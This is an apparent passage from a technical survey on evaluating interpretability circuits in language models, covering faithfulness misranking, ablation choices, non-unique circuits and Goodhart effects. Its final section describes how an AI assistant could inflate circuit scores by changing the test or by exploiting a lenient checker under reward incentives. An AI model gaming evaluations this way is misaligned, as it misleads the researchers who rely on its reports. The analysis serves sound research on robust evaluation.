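| Agreement with the model's answers | | 100% | 50% |

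W gets the better F, although its answer to the first prompt differs from the model's. This counts as a misranking, but one could reasonably call W the better copy, since its probabilities are never off by more than 0.04. So a misranking is a disagreement between two measures, and how bad it is depends partly on how many answers differ from the model's.

### Edited copies of reference circuits

In the first experiment, the researchers removed components at random from each reference circuit and added the same number from outside it, without using a search algorithm. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit, made 30 versions at each level, and kept every version however badly it performed.

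The table shows how often F misranked two such edited circuits on the pretrained models. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, for the misranked pairs.

| Task | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
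| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Resampling did best on all four tasks. On Greater-Than, F under zero ablation was wrong more often than right. Under this metric, 26 of the 30 versions in which half the edges were random replacements scored higher than the published circuit. Circuits edited this much completed the year correctly 56% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit.

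No simple rule predicts which ablation method will give misleading scores in a given case. When the researchers compared the published IOI circuit with its edited versions, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs, while zero ablation misranked only 3.9%. Errors didn't increase steadily with heavier editing. Under mean ablation, edited IOI circuits wrongly scored higher than the original in 2 of 30 cases after a single replacement, in 25 of 30 after replacing 5% of the edges, and in none after replacing half.

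The InterpBench results matter because the correct circuit is known. Faithfulness scores computed with resampling misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. With zero ablation, the rate reached about 70% on two tasks. On one of these, edited circuits with a lower Q outscored the planted circuit in 129 of 180 comparisons, even though they matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. An assistant using that score would have had good reason to discard the correct circuit.

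### Circuits that search algorithms found

Random edits are unlike what an assistant would submit, so the researchers also ran four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which optimises a mask over the edges. Each method ran 30 times on each of the fourteen tasks, for 1,680 circuits in all. The researchers cut every circuit to exactly the size of the reference, removed duplicates, and compared circuits only with others from the same method and task. For the four pretrained-model tasks, the misranking rates and average losses were:

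| Method | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, these rates are two to five times those for most of the edited circuits, but the losses are mostly smaller. This is probably because the candidates are closer in quality. The edited IOI circuits range from almost intact to mostly random, with average Q falling from 99% to 48%, so most pairs are easy to order. EAP-IG searches for good circuits, and the IOI circuits it found have an average Q of 98%. When the researchers compared only IOI circuits with a single edited edge, misranking under resampling rose from 6% to 26%, about the same as for EAP-IG.

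On InterpBench, the misranking rates with resampling ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for Edge-SP. EAP-IG's rate was low partly because most of its circuits agreed with the model on every answer, so they tied on Q, and tied circuits cannot be misranked.

Changing the formula doesn't prevent misranking. The researchers repeated the comparison with the logit difference and with the probability difference, which is the probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Under resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits on the pretrained models, the logit difference 16.4%, and the probability difference 17.6%.

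The three scores were also often wrong on the same comparisons. Across the three ablations, all three were higher for the worse circuit in 1,354 of the 15,948 comparisons on these tasks. In 144 of those, its Q was at least 5 points lower. Excluding ties in Q, all three scores were wrong together in 10% of comparisons, whereas independent errors at the same rates would coincide in about 4%. Large losses were more common among edited circuits, where 2,378 of 5,809 shared errors involved a loss of at least 5 points. Agreement between the three scores is therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

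However, the logit and probability differences in this experiment score a circuit on how well it does the task, while Q mostly scores it on how closely it matches the model, including the model's mistakes. Some disagreement therefore follows from how the metrics are defined. The probability difference did especially badly on edited Docstring circuits, misranking 53% of pairs under resampling, compared with 5.6% for KL. One possible reason is that a circuit that gives every argument name zero probability scores 0, which is higher than the −0.1 scored by a circuit that gives the right name 0.3 and the wrong names 0.4 in total.

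### How serious the misrankings are

Of the 5,316 pairs of discovered circuits on the pretrained models, 822 tie on Q. Among the rest, KL favoured the worse circuit in 21% of pairs under resampling, 33% under mean ablation and 49% under zero ablation. A coin toss would favour the worse circuit in about 50% of pairs, so KL with resampling does help identify the better circuit, while KL with zero ablation is about as useful as chance for these candidates.

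Most mistakes under resampling are also small. When F misranks a pair, the average loss is 1.4 percentage points of Q. Averaged over all pairs, including those F orders correctly, the loss is about a quarter of a point per choice. With zero ablation, the corresponding figure is 2.3 points.

Many of the small losses may be noise. For most of these tasks, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 test prompts with three donors each), so a single answer changes it by a third of a point. The median misranked pair under resampling differs by 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. A new set of prompts could easily reverse the order of such pairs. The researchers set no minimum difference when they counted misrankings, so the rates of 13% to 24% include these near-ties. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings under resampling involve a difference of 5 points or more.

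Q itself is only an indirect measure of what happens inside the intact model, because it comes from running the circuit with everything else resampled. When F uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, some of their disagreement comes from the difference between the two kinds of ablation, which Miller and colleagues had described. If the researchers had measured Q with zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

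Two results offer some support for judging circuits by Q. The planted circuits have a Q of 97% to 100%, as they should, and average Q generally falls as random components replace more of a reference circuit. But Q barely falls on one InterpBench task, where circuits still agree with the model on 90% of answers when three quarters of their edges are replacements, so it is a poor measure of which circuit is better there. That task also has the highest misranking rate under zero ablation.

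The comparison with resampling on both sides is more convincing, because F and Q then differ only in their prompts and in whether they compare distributions or answers. The rates and losses are also smallest in this comparison.

### Context distortion

The researchers attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs that the circuit's own parts receive. A head that normally reads from forty other components may now get real signals from five of them and replacements from the rest. These replacements can disrupt one circuit more than another, so the less disrupted circuit may get the higher score.

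For example, suppose a model multiplies a task signal by a second signal that is 1 on every prompt. Circuit A contains the multiplying part but not the source of the constant. Circuit B contains a cruder part that works without the constant but matches the model's answer only 70% of the time. Resampling replaces the constant with its value on another prompt, which is also 1, so A still agrees with the model every time. Zero ablation replaces the constant with 0, which makes A's output 0, so B gets the higher score.

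It is debatable whether that is a mistake. Zero ablation may have broken a good circuit, or it may have revealed that the circuit lacked a part, the source of the constant. Miller and colleagues' argument supports the second reading, because under zero ablation the circuit's task includes producing the constant. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* favours the first reading but doesn't rule out the second, since it suggests that future methods should test whether the sources of such supporting signals belong in the circuit.

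To test the explanation, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search experiment, some of which included the reference circuit. They chose pairs whose Q differed by at least 0.5 points (3.4 on average) and that F misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. Half the pairs came from resampling and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation.

For each pair, they recorded the intact model's signals on the same prompt and fed some of them back into the connections that the circuits exclude, leaving the circuits unchanged. They grouped these connections by the component they lead into and chose groups at random, trying ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A case counted as repaired if some selection gave the better circuit the higher score on the validation prompts and again on the test prompts.

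Restoring connections repaired 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring a selection at the 5% level was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections.

This shows that which of two circuits scores higher can depend on a few of the signals the test replaces. It is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original mistake, for three reasons.

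- Each case had up to 50 attempts. If a random selection had only a 10% chance of reversing a pair, 50 independent attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. The attempts here are not independent, but the number still makes a high success rate less surprising.
- There was no control group. Running the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration reverses a *right* order. If that happened nearly as often, restoration would merely be shuffling the scores.
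- The restored signals can contain the answer. Restoring the output of an excluded Name Mover Head would hand the circuit the name "John", which it might be unable to work out by itself. The researchers acknowledge this and present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

In the resampling cases, the researchers also measured Q under resampling, so the order they treat as correct came from the same distorted context. Restoring the signals might have changed which circuit agreed with the model more often, but they did not measure Q again afterwards. If so, the "repair" moved F towards an outdated order.

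### Patches that use a dormant route

An intervention can also produce the right output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches that replace a component's activation along only one direction. Researchers use such patches to find where inside a component the model stores a feature.

A toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. H1 equals x but has an output weight of 0. H2 has an output weight of 2 but is always 0. H3 equals x and has an output weight of 1, so the output comes entirely from H3.

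For x = 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that weights H1 and H2 equally. The runs differ by 4 in H1 and by 0 in H2, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the patched direction carried the input, but H3 hasn't changed. The output changed because the patch carried over variation in H1, which the output ignores, and activated H2, which is normally inactive.

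Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Patching it seemed to change the model's information about the positions of the names in IOI, although Wang and colleagues had found that the layer contributes almost nothing. They call this an interpretability illusion. They don't reject such patches in general, and they found another direction for the same information that held up under further experiments.

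Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a patch that exploits this reveals a fact about the network. They also criticise the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checks whether the patch still works. In the toy network, even the direction of H3 fails this test, because patching it after the removal moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

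The removal shortens the direction, and the result of 1.8 depends on using it at that reduced length. According to the reply, Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the direction to length 1, which should make the failure worse. Instead, the patch then gives 5, the full effect. But the suspicious direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction. So the toy network can't show whether the test works.

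The reply makes a better argument about GPT-2 small. The model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, but patches in the MLP layers produced the predicted change of answer at most 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the logit difference moved. As with F and Q, a graded measure and a count of answers led to different conclusions about the same intervention.

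Both papers study directions inside a component, so they don't show that circuits made of whole heads and edges have the same problem. The warning applies more directly to an assistant that uses gradient descent to find a direction with the desired effect on the output, because the search selects for a successful patch regardless of the pathway through which the patch works.

### What one score can rank

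KL with resampling is good at distinguishing a sound circuit from a badly damaged one. In the experiment with edited circuits, an edited circuit with a lower Q than the reference outscored it in 31 of 630 comparisons on the pretrained models and in 50 of 1,769 on InterpBench. The edited circuit was less than 5 points worse in all 81 cases. An assistant can reasonably use the score to discard poor candidates.

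A faithfulness score is much less useful for choosing among good candidates from the same search method, where a fifth of the selections can be wrong. The median difference in KL between these misranked pairs is 0.04. Treating circuits that close as tied would make sense, but setting the margin properly would also require knowing how far apart correctly ranked pairs usually are. Scores from different ablations can't be ranked against each other, so a comparison is meaningful only if all six of Miller and colleagues' choices are the same for every candidate.

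Even the highest-scoring circuit may match the model poorly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the published Docstring circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers, and the best of the four search methods averages 37%. The same circuit looked excellent in its original test, where it got 58% of answers correct and the full model got 56%. That test resampled heads rather than edges, and it compared accuracy, which can be equal even when two systems give different answers. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also found that the Docstring and IOI circuits fail to behave like the full model on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks. They looked for the worst inputs, so the IOI circuit can fail their test and still reach a Q of 99%.

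A perfect Q also does not identify the mechanism, because {A} and {B} would both reach that score in the model with two routes to the answer.

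## Whether passing all three scores singles out one mechanism

Many circuits can reach the same faithfulness score, but Hanna and colleagues expected a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique". This is plausible because a complete and minimal circuit contains everything the behaviour uses and nothing else, so two circuits that pass all three tests should contain nearly the same parts. In the two-route model, only {A, B} passes all three.

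Hanna and colleagues could not check this for their own circuits, because the subset test takes a lot of compute and they saw no obvious way to choose which parts to remove. The second premise therefore depends on whether the commonly used tests, which take less compute, also rule out all but one circuit.

### Two accurate subgraphs with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that pass the usual checks while sharing as few edges as possible. They started from DiscoGP, a form of mask optimisation that gives every edge e a trainable number l_e. The function σ squashes this number to a value between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the edge stays. The search minimises a sum of penalties for poor task performance, for too many edges and for incompleteness. Chen and colleagues added a fourth penalty, for overlap with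 the set R of edges that earlier searches had selected:

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

|E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. Keeping an edge from R now costs something, so the search has a reason to look elsewhere. A weight on the penalty sets how strong that reason is.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two subgraphs:

| | Smaller subgraph | Larger subgraph |
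|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 (3.56% of the graph) | 1,289 (3.97%) |
| Accuracy in isolation | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The complement is everything outside the subgraph. The two subgraphs share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, even though the search penalized every shared edge. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance.

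The 4.1% figure is also unusually low. In a series of 20 searches with the penalty, the first two subgraphs share 213 of 1,654 edges (13%). Two searches that differ only in their random seed share 18.5% of their edges. Still, all of these figures are far below the overlap one would expect if the searches were converging on a single circuit. Eight other test sets, covering grammar and Python documentation, yielded pairs of subgraphs with 5% to 11% overlap and accuracies of at least 91%.

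The 20 penalised searches on IOI produced subgraphs that averaged 928 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together the subgraphs used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in every subgraph. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. But 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, so the 11 edges that appear every time despite the penalty look a lot like a small core.

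Other search methods are unstable too. ACDC visits the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. When the researchers varied that order, ACDC selected 608 different edges across all the runs, but only 174 of them appeared in every run.

### How strict the three tests were

Chen and colleagues call their subgraphs faithful, sparse and complete, but they use weak versions of all three properties.

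Accuracy here means that the subgraph gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". A subgraph that gives "John" only a slightly higher probability, or gives both names almost none, passes as easily as one that reproduces the model's whole output. A stricter score rules out more subgraphs. With Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, the least similar pair of IOI circuits from different seeds overlapped by 34% when the search minimised KL divergence over the whole output distribution, and by 6.4% when it only had to get the task right. Chen and colleagues suspect that matching the whole distribution merely retains edges unrelated to the task, which makes the method look stable. However, the overlap would also rise if fewer circuits could meet the stricter requirement.

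Completeness here means that the complement fails, a test that the circuit {S, A} passed earlier despite lacking a backup.

Zero ablation makes this kind of completeness easier to achieve because it can break a model even when the removed parts were unimportant. Removing 1,158 random edges from the same layers would be a useful control. If the model also dropped to about 50%, the complement's failure would provide little evidence about the chosen edges.

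The subgraphs are sparse compared with the full model but far from minimal. The 11 edges common to all 20 subgraphs reach over 90% accuracy by themselves, so the other edges, about 99% of an average subgraph, account for less than ten percentage points of accuracy. The 4.1% overlap therefore mostly reflects edges that hardly affect accuracy on this test.

The two subgraphs also share many components. Each uses about 70% of the heads, MLP layers and other nodes. Of the nodes used by at least one subgraph, 64% appear in both, compared with about 54% for random selections of the same size. Chen and colleagues reasonably say that the subgraphs differ in their wiring. But someone who looked only at lists of heads would have trouble telling them apart, and neither list would be much use as an explanation.

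### A complement that contains the other subgraph

The complement of the smaller subgraph does no better than guessing, even though it contains 93% of the larger subgraph, which gets every answer right by itself. Of the complement's 31,333 edges, 1,193 belong to the larger subgraph. It lacks only the 96 edges that the two subgraphs share.

Two explanations are possible, and both may be partly right. The larger subgraph may depend on some of the 96 shared edges, in which case the two subgraphs are not independent. Or the other 30,140 edges in the complement may disrupt the larger subgraph, which would mean that adding edges to a working circuit can break it.

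Adding edges can easily do this if some parts of the model work against the right answer. Suppose that a model has three parts, P, Q and N, which add +2, +2 and −3 to its preference for "John":

| Parts left running | Preference for "John" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and N (the full model) | +1 | right |
| P alone | +2 | right |
| Q alone | +2 | right |
| Q and N (P's complement) | −1 | wrong |
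| P and N (Q's complement) | −1 | wrong |

The circuits {P} and {Q} have no components in common. Each gets the right answer and its complement fails, so both are faithful and complete by the criteria above. But the intact model needs both P and Q, because neither outweighs N by itself. A report naming only one of them as the mechanism would therefore be wrong. Comparing the logit differences (2 for the circuit, 1 for the model) would reveal the problem, and so would the subset test.

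Two more runs would show which explanation applies to the IOI subgraphs. The first would run the larger subgraph without the 96 edges it shares with the smaller one. If it still worked, the other edges in the smaller subgraph's complement must be disrupting it. The second would return the 96 shared edges to that complement. If that restored the answer, the complement had failed because it lacked those edges.

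Either way, the subgraphs differ from the routes in the two-route model, where the complement of one route still gives the right answer. The IOI subgraphs count as complete because their complements fail, and this failure is evidence against the subgraphs being two independent mechanisms that could each do the task in the intact model.

### The three-edge subgraph

Some evidence favours a shared bottleneck. Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that still worked and found one with three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value channel of one attention head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), and from that head to the output. Under zero ablation, this chain picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

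Removing these three edges from the IOI subgraphs lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers barred a new search from using those edges, it found no subgraph with accuracy above 80%. So the subgraphs that looked almost unrelated seem to rely on the same short path.

That path is a strange candidate for the model's mechanism. Wang and colleagues classified this head as one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the right answer's score in the intact model. In isolation, the head receives nothing through its query and key channels, so it should attend to every word equally. A head that lowers the score of each name it reads would then lower "Mary" twice and "John" once, leaving "John" ahead. This is probably how three edges solve most of the task. If so, they don't detect a repeated name or move that information anywhere, and the head has the opposite of its usual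 effect.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these edges are dispensable, since removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This is odd for a chain, because one cut already stops everything travelling along it, so the second cut must lower accuracy by some other route. Removing the last two edges is the hardest case to explain, because once the head is disconnected from the output, its input from the first MLP layer can matter only through the few components after the head.

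They also argue that searches without the three edges succeed if IOI is split by the order of the names. The right answer is always the first name in one half, as in the running example, and always the second name in the other. A subgraph that copies the first name would score 100% on the first half without detecting that "Mary" is repeated. Success on each half separately is therefore weak evidence of another way to do the whole task.

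### The theoretical argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that several faithful circuits with little overlap must exist. They treat each edge as adding a fixed vector to the model's output scores on the test prompts, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. They divide the space of possible sums into small cells of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per cell, two in the same cell will also have little overlap.

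The argument needs several assumptions:

- Contributions simply add up, with no normalisation layers.
- The effect of each edge on the output is approximately linear for the prompts in question.
- The full model prefers its top answer by more than 2δ, and every pruned circuit in question stays within δ of the full model's scores.

The theorem relies mostly on its last assumption. A circuit whose scores are that close to the model's gives the same answers as the model, so the theorem assumes the faithfulness it is meant to establish. The counting argument shows only that two circuits are close to *each other*, and both could be wrong in the same way.

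The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof uses a coarse graph with 13 edges per layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. The bound on the number of cells at least doubles with each output score tracked, so two scores per prompt (one per name) bring it to 2¹⁵⁶ with only 78 prompts, fewer than ordinary test sets contain. The theorem correctly implies that a model has several faithful circuits if it contains redundant sets of edges, but whether GPT-2 small contains them is an empirical question.

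### Networks small enough to check every circuit

A search finds only some of the circuits that would pass. To find all of them, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute logical functions and tested every candidate. They call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria. The term comes from statistics, where it means that data and assumptions determine a model's parameters uniquely.

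One of their networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its 18 connections can form 262,144 different sets, few enough for a computer to try them all.

The tests covered both of the usual approaches to explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then assign a logic gate to each of its neurons. The second is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under the same interventions on the network and the algorithm. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these have different intermediate steps.

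Neither direction gave a unique result. Many circuits reproduced the network with zero error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent assignments of gates. Several algorithms matched the same network perfectly under intervention, and one algorithm could match several different groups of neurons. The researchers checked every candidate, so these multiple answers result from the criteria themselves rather than from an unlucky search.

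A circuit passes here if it gives the network's answers, so the criterion is faithfulness alone. The experiment refutes the idea that a perfect faithfulness score identifies a mechanism, but it does not test Hanna and colleagues' expectation, which also requires completeness. The second direction is a harder test because it requires the right response to every intervention on the algorithm's steps. Several candidates still pass, which counts against the second premise.

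### Parallel mechanisms or products of the search

Chen and colleagues believe that language models really do contain many mechanisms for one task, all active during normal operation, unlike backups.

The search may also build its subgraphs rather than find them. Mask optimisation adjusts more than 32,000 switches until the remaining edges give the right answers, much as training adjusts weights. The objective doesn't require the edges to do the same thing in isolation as they do in the intact model. The three-edge subgraph looks as if it was built this way, since its one head seems to help in isolation but hinder in the intact model.

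To tell these possibilities apart, one has to intervene on the intact model. The experimenter would leave the 96 shared edges alone and use resampling to corrupt the edges that belong to only one of the subgraphs, first separately and then together:

| Edges corrupted | Two parallel mechanisms | Model uses only the smaller subgraph | Model uses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,062 edges found only in the smaller | right | wrong | right |
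| 1,193 edges found only in the larger | right | right | right |
| Both sets | wrong | wrong | right |

Corrupting both sets of edges together is essential, because removing a redundant mechanism alone has the same effect as removing an unused one. Corrupting the same number of random edges from the same layers would provide a baseline for the damage. A dormant backup would produce the same results as an active parallel route, so the experimenter would also have to check whether both sets of edges carry information about the names in an ordinary run.

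A second control would repeat the mask search on a copy of GPT-2 small with shuffled weights. If the search still found accurate subgraphs, accuracy alone would be poor evidence that a trained model uses a subgraph found this way.

On current evidence, the failing complements and the three-edge path make it likely that much of the variety Chen and colleagues found comes from the search and from their lenient tests. Passing the checks still does not single out one circuit, because their method can give an assistant many different circuits that pass, whatever the intact model does.

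### Different circuits that give the same answers

Two circuits can differ without representing different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers made versions with words from four frequency bands, plus a control that mixed them, and ran ACDC three times on each version in each model, producing 75 circuits.

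Almost all of the difference between circuits from different bands came from rerunning the search with new examples. In the largest model, these circuits looked specialised because they overlapped by 37% on average and were bigger for rarer words, but two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38%.

The researchers then took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the "specific" edges helped the other bands almost as much as their own. Adding the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed nearly the same gap. Quite different additions can therefore complete the same common core, which suggests that many edges are interchangeable.

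The claim in the title, that there is one mechanism, is harder to establish. Three results support it, with different strength:

- Circuits work on each other's inputs. However, {A} and {B} in the two-route model would also pass this test, since both give the right answer on every input.
- Swapping the model's internal state between prompts from different bands changes the output as expected at least 94% of the time, except in the smallest model. But the swap works best late in the network, when the model has largely determined its answer, so it reveals little about how the model got there.
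- The heads known to perform copying fall mostly in the common core. Some of them look at the previous word, and others use that information to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. This is the best evidence of a shared mechanism, because it concerns what the components do.

The researchers also built a positive control, a task in which a cue tells small models either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer. Their tests correctly found two separate mechanisms, but these give different answers, so their circuits are bound to fail on each other's prompts. Two mechanisms that give the same answer would be much harder to detect. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both a model with real redundancy and a method that chooses arbitrarily among equivalent subgraphs. They add that only ablating several circuits would provide specific evidence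 of redundancy.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Whether circuits appear to differ also depends on which edges the test preserves. Edge-level evaluation keeps exactly the edges in the circuit, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 40 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, edge-level evaluation keeps only that one and source-level evaluation keeps all 40.

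In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 when evaluated at edge level. Source-level evaluation raised this by 0.85, to about 0.97, which made a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In the smallest model, the increase was 0.22.

Source-level evaluation also hides differences between circuits that matter for uniqueness. Two circuits that use the same components get the same score, even if they have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues' subgraphs each include about 70% of the nodes, so a source-level test would restore much of the network and could hardly distinguish them. An assistant that claims a circuit contains particular edges should therefore report edge-level scores.

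### "A circuit" or "the circuit"

An assistant whose subgraph passes the usual checks can claim, in a limited sense, to have found *a* circuit. The subgraph's edges produce the right answers under a stated ablation, and the rest of the model does not. For the smaller IOI subgraph, the assistant could accurately claim that 1,158 edges are enough to rank the right name above the wrong one when all other edges are set to zero.

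Calling a circuit *the* circuit requires evidence that no other circuit does as well. The assistant can start by repeating the search with different seeds, examples and ablations, and with a penalty for overlap between circuits. This needs little human time, since Bayat Makou and colleagues' whole pipeline for 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. If the repeated searches find very different circuits with similar scores, the assistant should report them all. Choosing the one with the highest score would not help, because circuits with close scores are often ranked in the wrong order.

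Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes much of the accidental variation, but a flaw in the test the runs share can also make them agree. Chen and colleagues' three edges came from the intersection of 20 searches, and zero ablation may explain why they appeared useful in all 20. Edges that recur under several kinds of ablation deserve more confidence, but corrupting them in the intact model must still affect its behavior.

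How much uniqueness matters depends on how the finding will be used. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could require explanations only to support prediction or control. One sufficient circuit may be enough to predict the model's answers on similar prompts, but removing the behaviour also requires finding the backups.

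## What happens when an assistant optimises the scores

The circuits in the earlier experiments came from random edits or standard search algorithms. An assistant can optimise the scores much harder by generating hundreds of candidates, using each score to decide what to try next, and sometimes changing the test itself. The third premise is that a score still means the same thing after this optimisation.

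The risk is the Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They describe a regulator who has a goal but can select only on a metric that correlates with it. In circuit research, the regulator is the person who accepts or rejects circuits, the goal is to find the model's real mechanism, and the metric is a score such as faithfulness.

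### Four Goodhart effects

The regressional effect occurs because every score contains some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Khadka's *MechRL*, for example, scores each circuit on twenty pairs of prompts. Some circuits score better on those twenty pairs than they would on another twenty, and the highest-scoring of many candidates is likely to be one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly harmless, because higher-scoring circuits are still better on average.

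The extremal effect occurs when selecting on a metric leads to unusual cases where the metric no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Among circuits of ordinary size, accuracy may be a fair guide to the mechanism. But a search for the smallest accurate circuit can end with one like the three-edge path for IOI, whose only head seems to improve performance in isolation but reduce it in the intact model.

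In the causal Goodhart effect, the regulator raises the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. In the simplest case, a teacher changes the grades without teaching anything. Similarly, an assistant can raise a circuit's score by changing the test and leaving the circuit alone. For example, ablating edges instead of heads raises the IOI circuit's score from 87% to close to 150%, without the assistant having to learn anything new about the model.

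The adversarial effect requires a second party with different aims. Suppose an assistant's training rewards it for every circuit a person accepts, and the person tests circuits only on sentences where the right answer is the first name. A circuit that copies the first name will pass, and an assistant that knows the test can look for such a circuit. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding them.

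### The best of 100 candidates

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an assistant proposes 100 circuits, and each circuit's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning circuit scores about 1.41 × 2.5 = 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's score, or about 1.8, comes from quality.

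Selecting by score is still useful. A circuit picked at random has an expected quality of 0, and the one with the highest true quality among the 100 has about 2.5, so selection achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. But anyone who takes the score at face value will think the circuit is twice as good as it is. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.4 and has an expected quality of 2.7. Searching more finds better circuits, but it also increases the overestimate.

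Assuming that quality and error have equal variances is generous when the candidates come from one good search method, because such circuits tend to be close in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of the error, quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in the scores. The best of 100 candidates then scores about 2.8 but has an expected quality of 0.6.

Scoring the winner again on new prompts can correct the overestimate only if the error came from the choice of prompts. The second score in the original example will then average 1.8. If the error came from the kind of ablation or the formula, the second score will have the same error and average 3.5 again.

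### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether selecting by score works at all can depend on how the errors in the scores are distributed. Normally distributed errors are almost never huge, but heavy-tailed errors occasionally are, even though most are modest. The probability that a heavy-tailed error exceeds a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that size increases.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the rewards used to train language models, but one of their results applies to selection in general. Let V be a candidate's quality and X an independent error, and keep only candidates whose score V + X is at least t. If X has a heavy enough tail compared with V, then as t rises,

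E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

So candidates that meet a very strict pass mark are only of average quality. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead keeps growing as the pass mark t rises.

Suppose one circuit in 50 triggers a fault in the test that adds a bonus to its score. The bonuses vary so widely (10, 1,000, 100,000) that the circuit with the largest one wins, whatever its quality. Among 100 candidates, the chance that at least one triggers the fault is 87%, and when that happens the winner is no better on average than a random pick. The fault therefore lowers the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to about 0.2. With 1,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly triggers the fault, so choosing the top scorer is no better on average than choosing at random.

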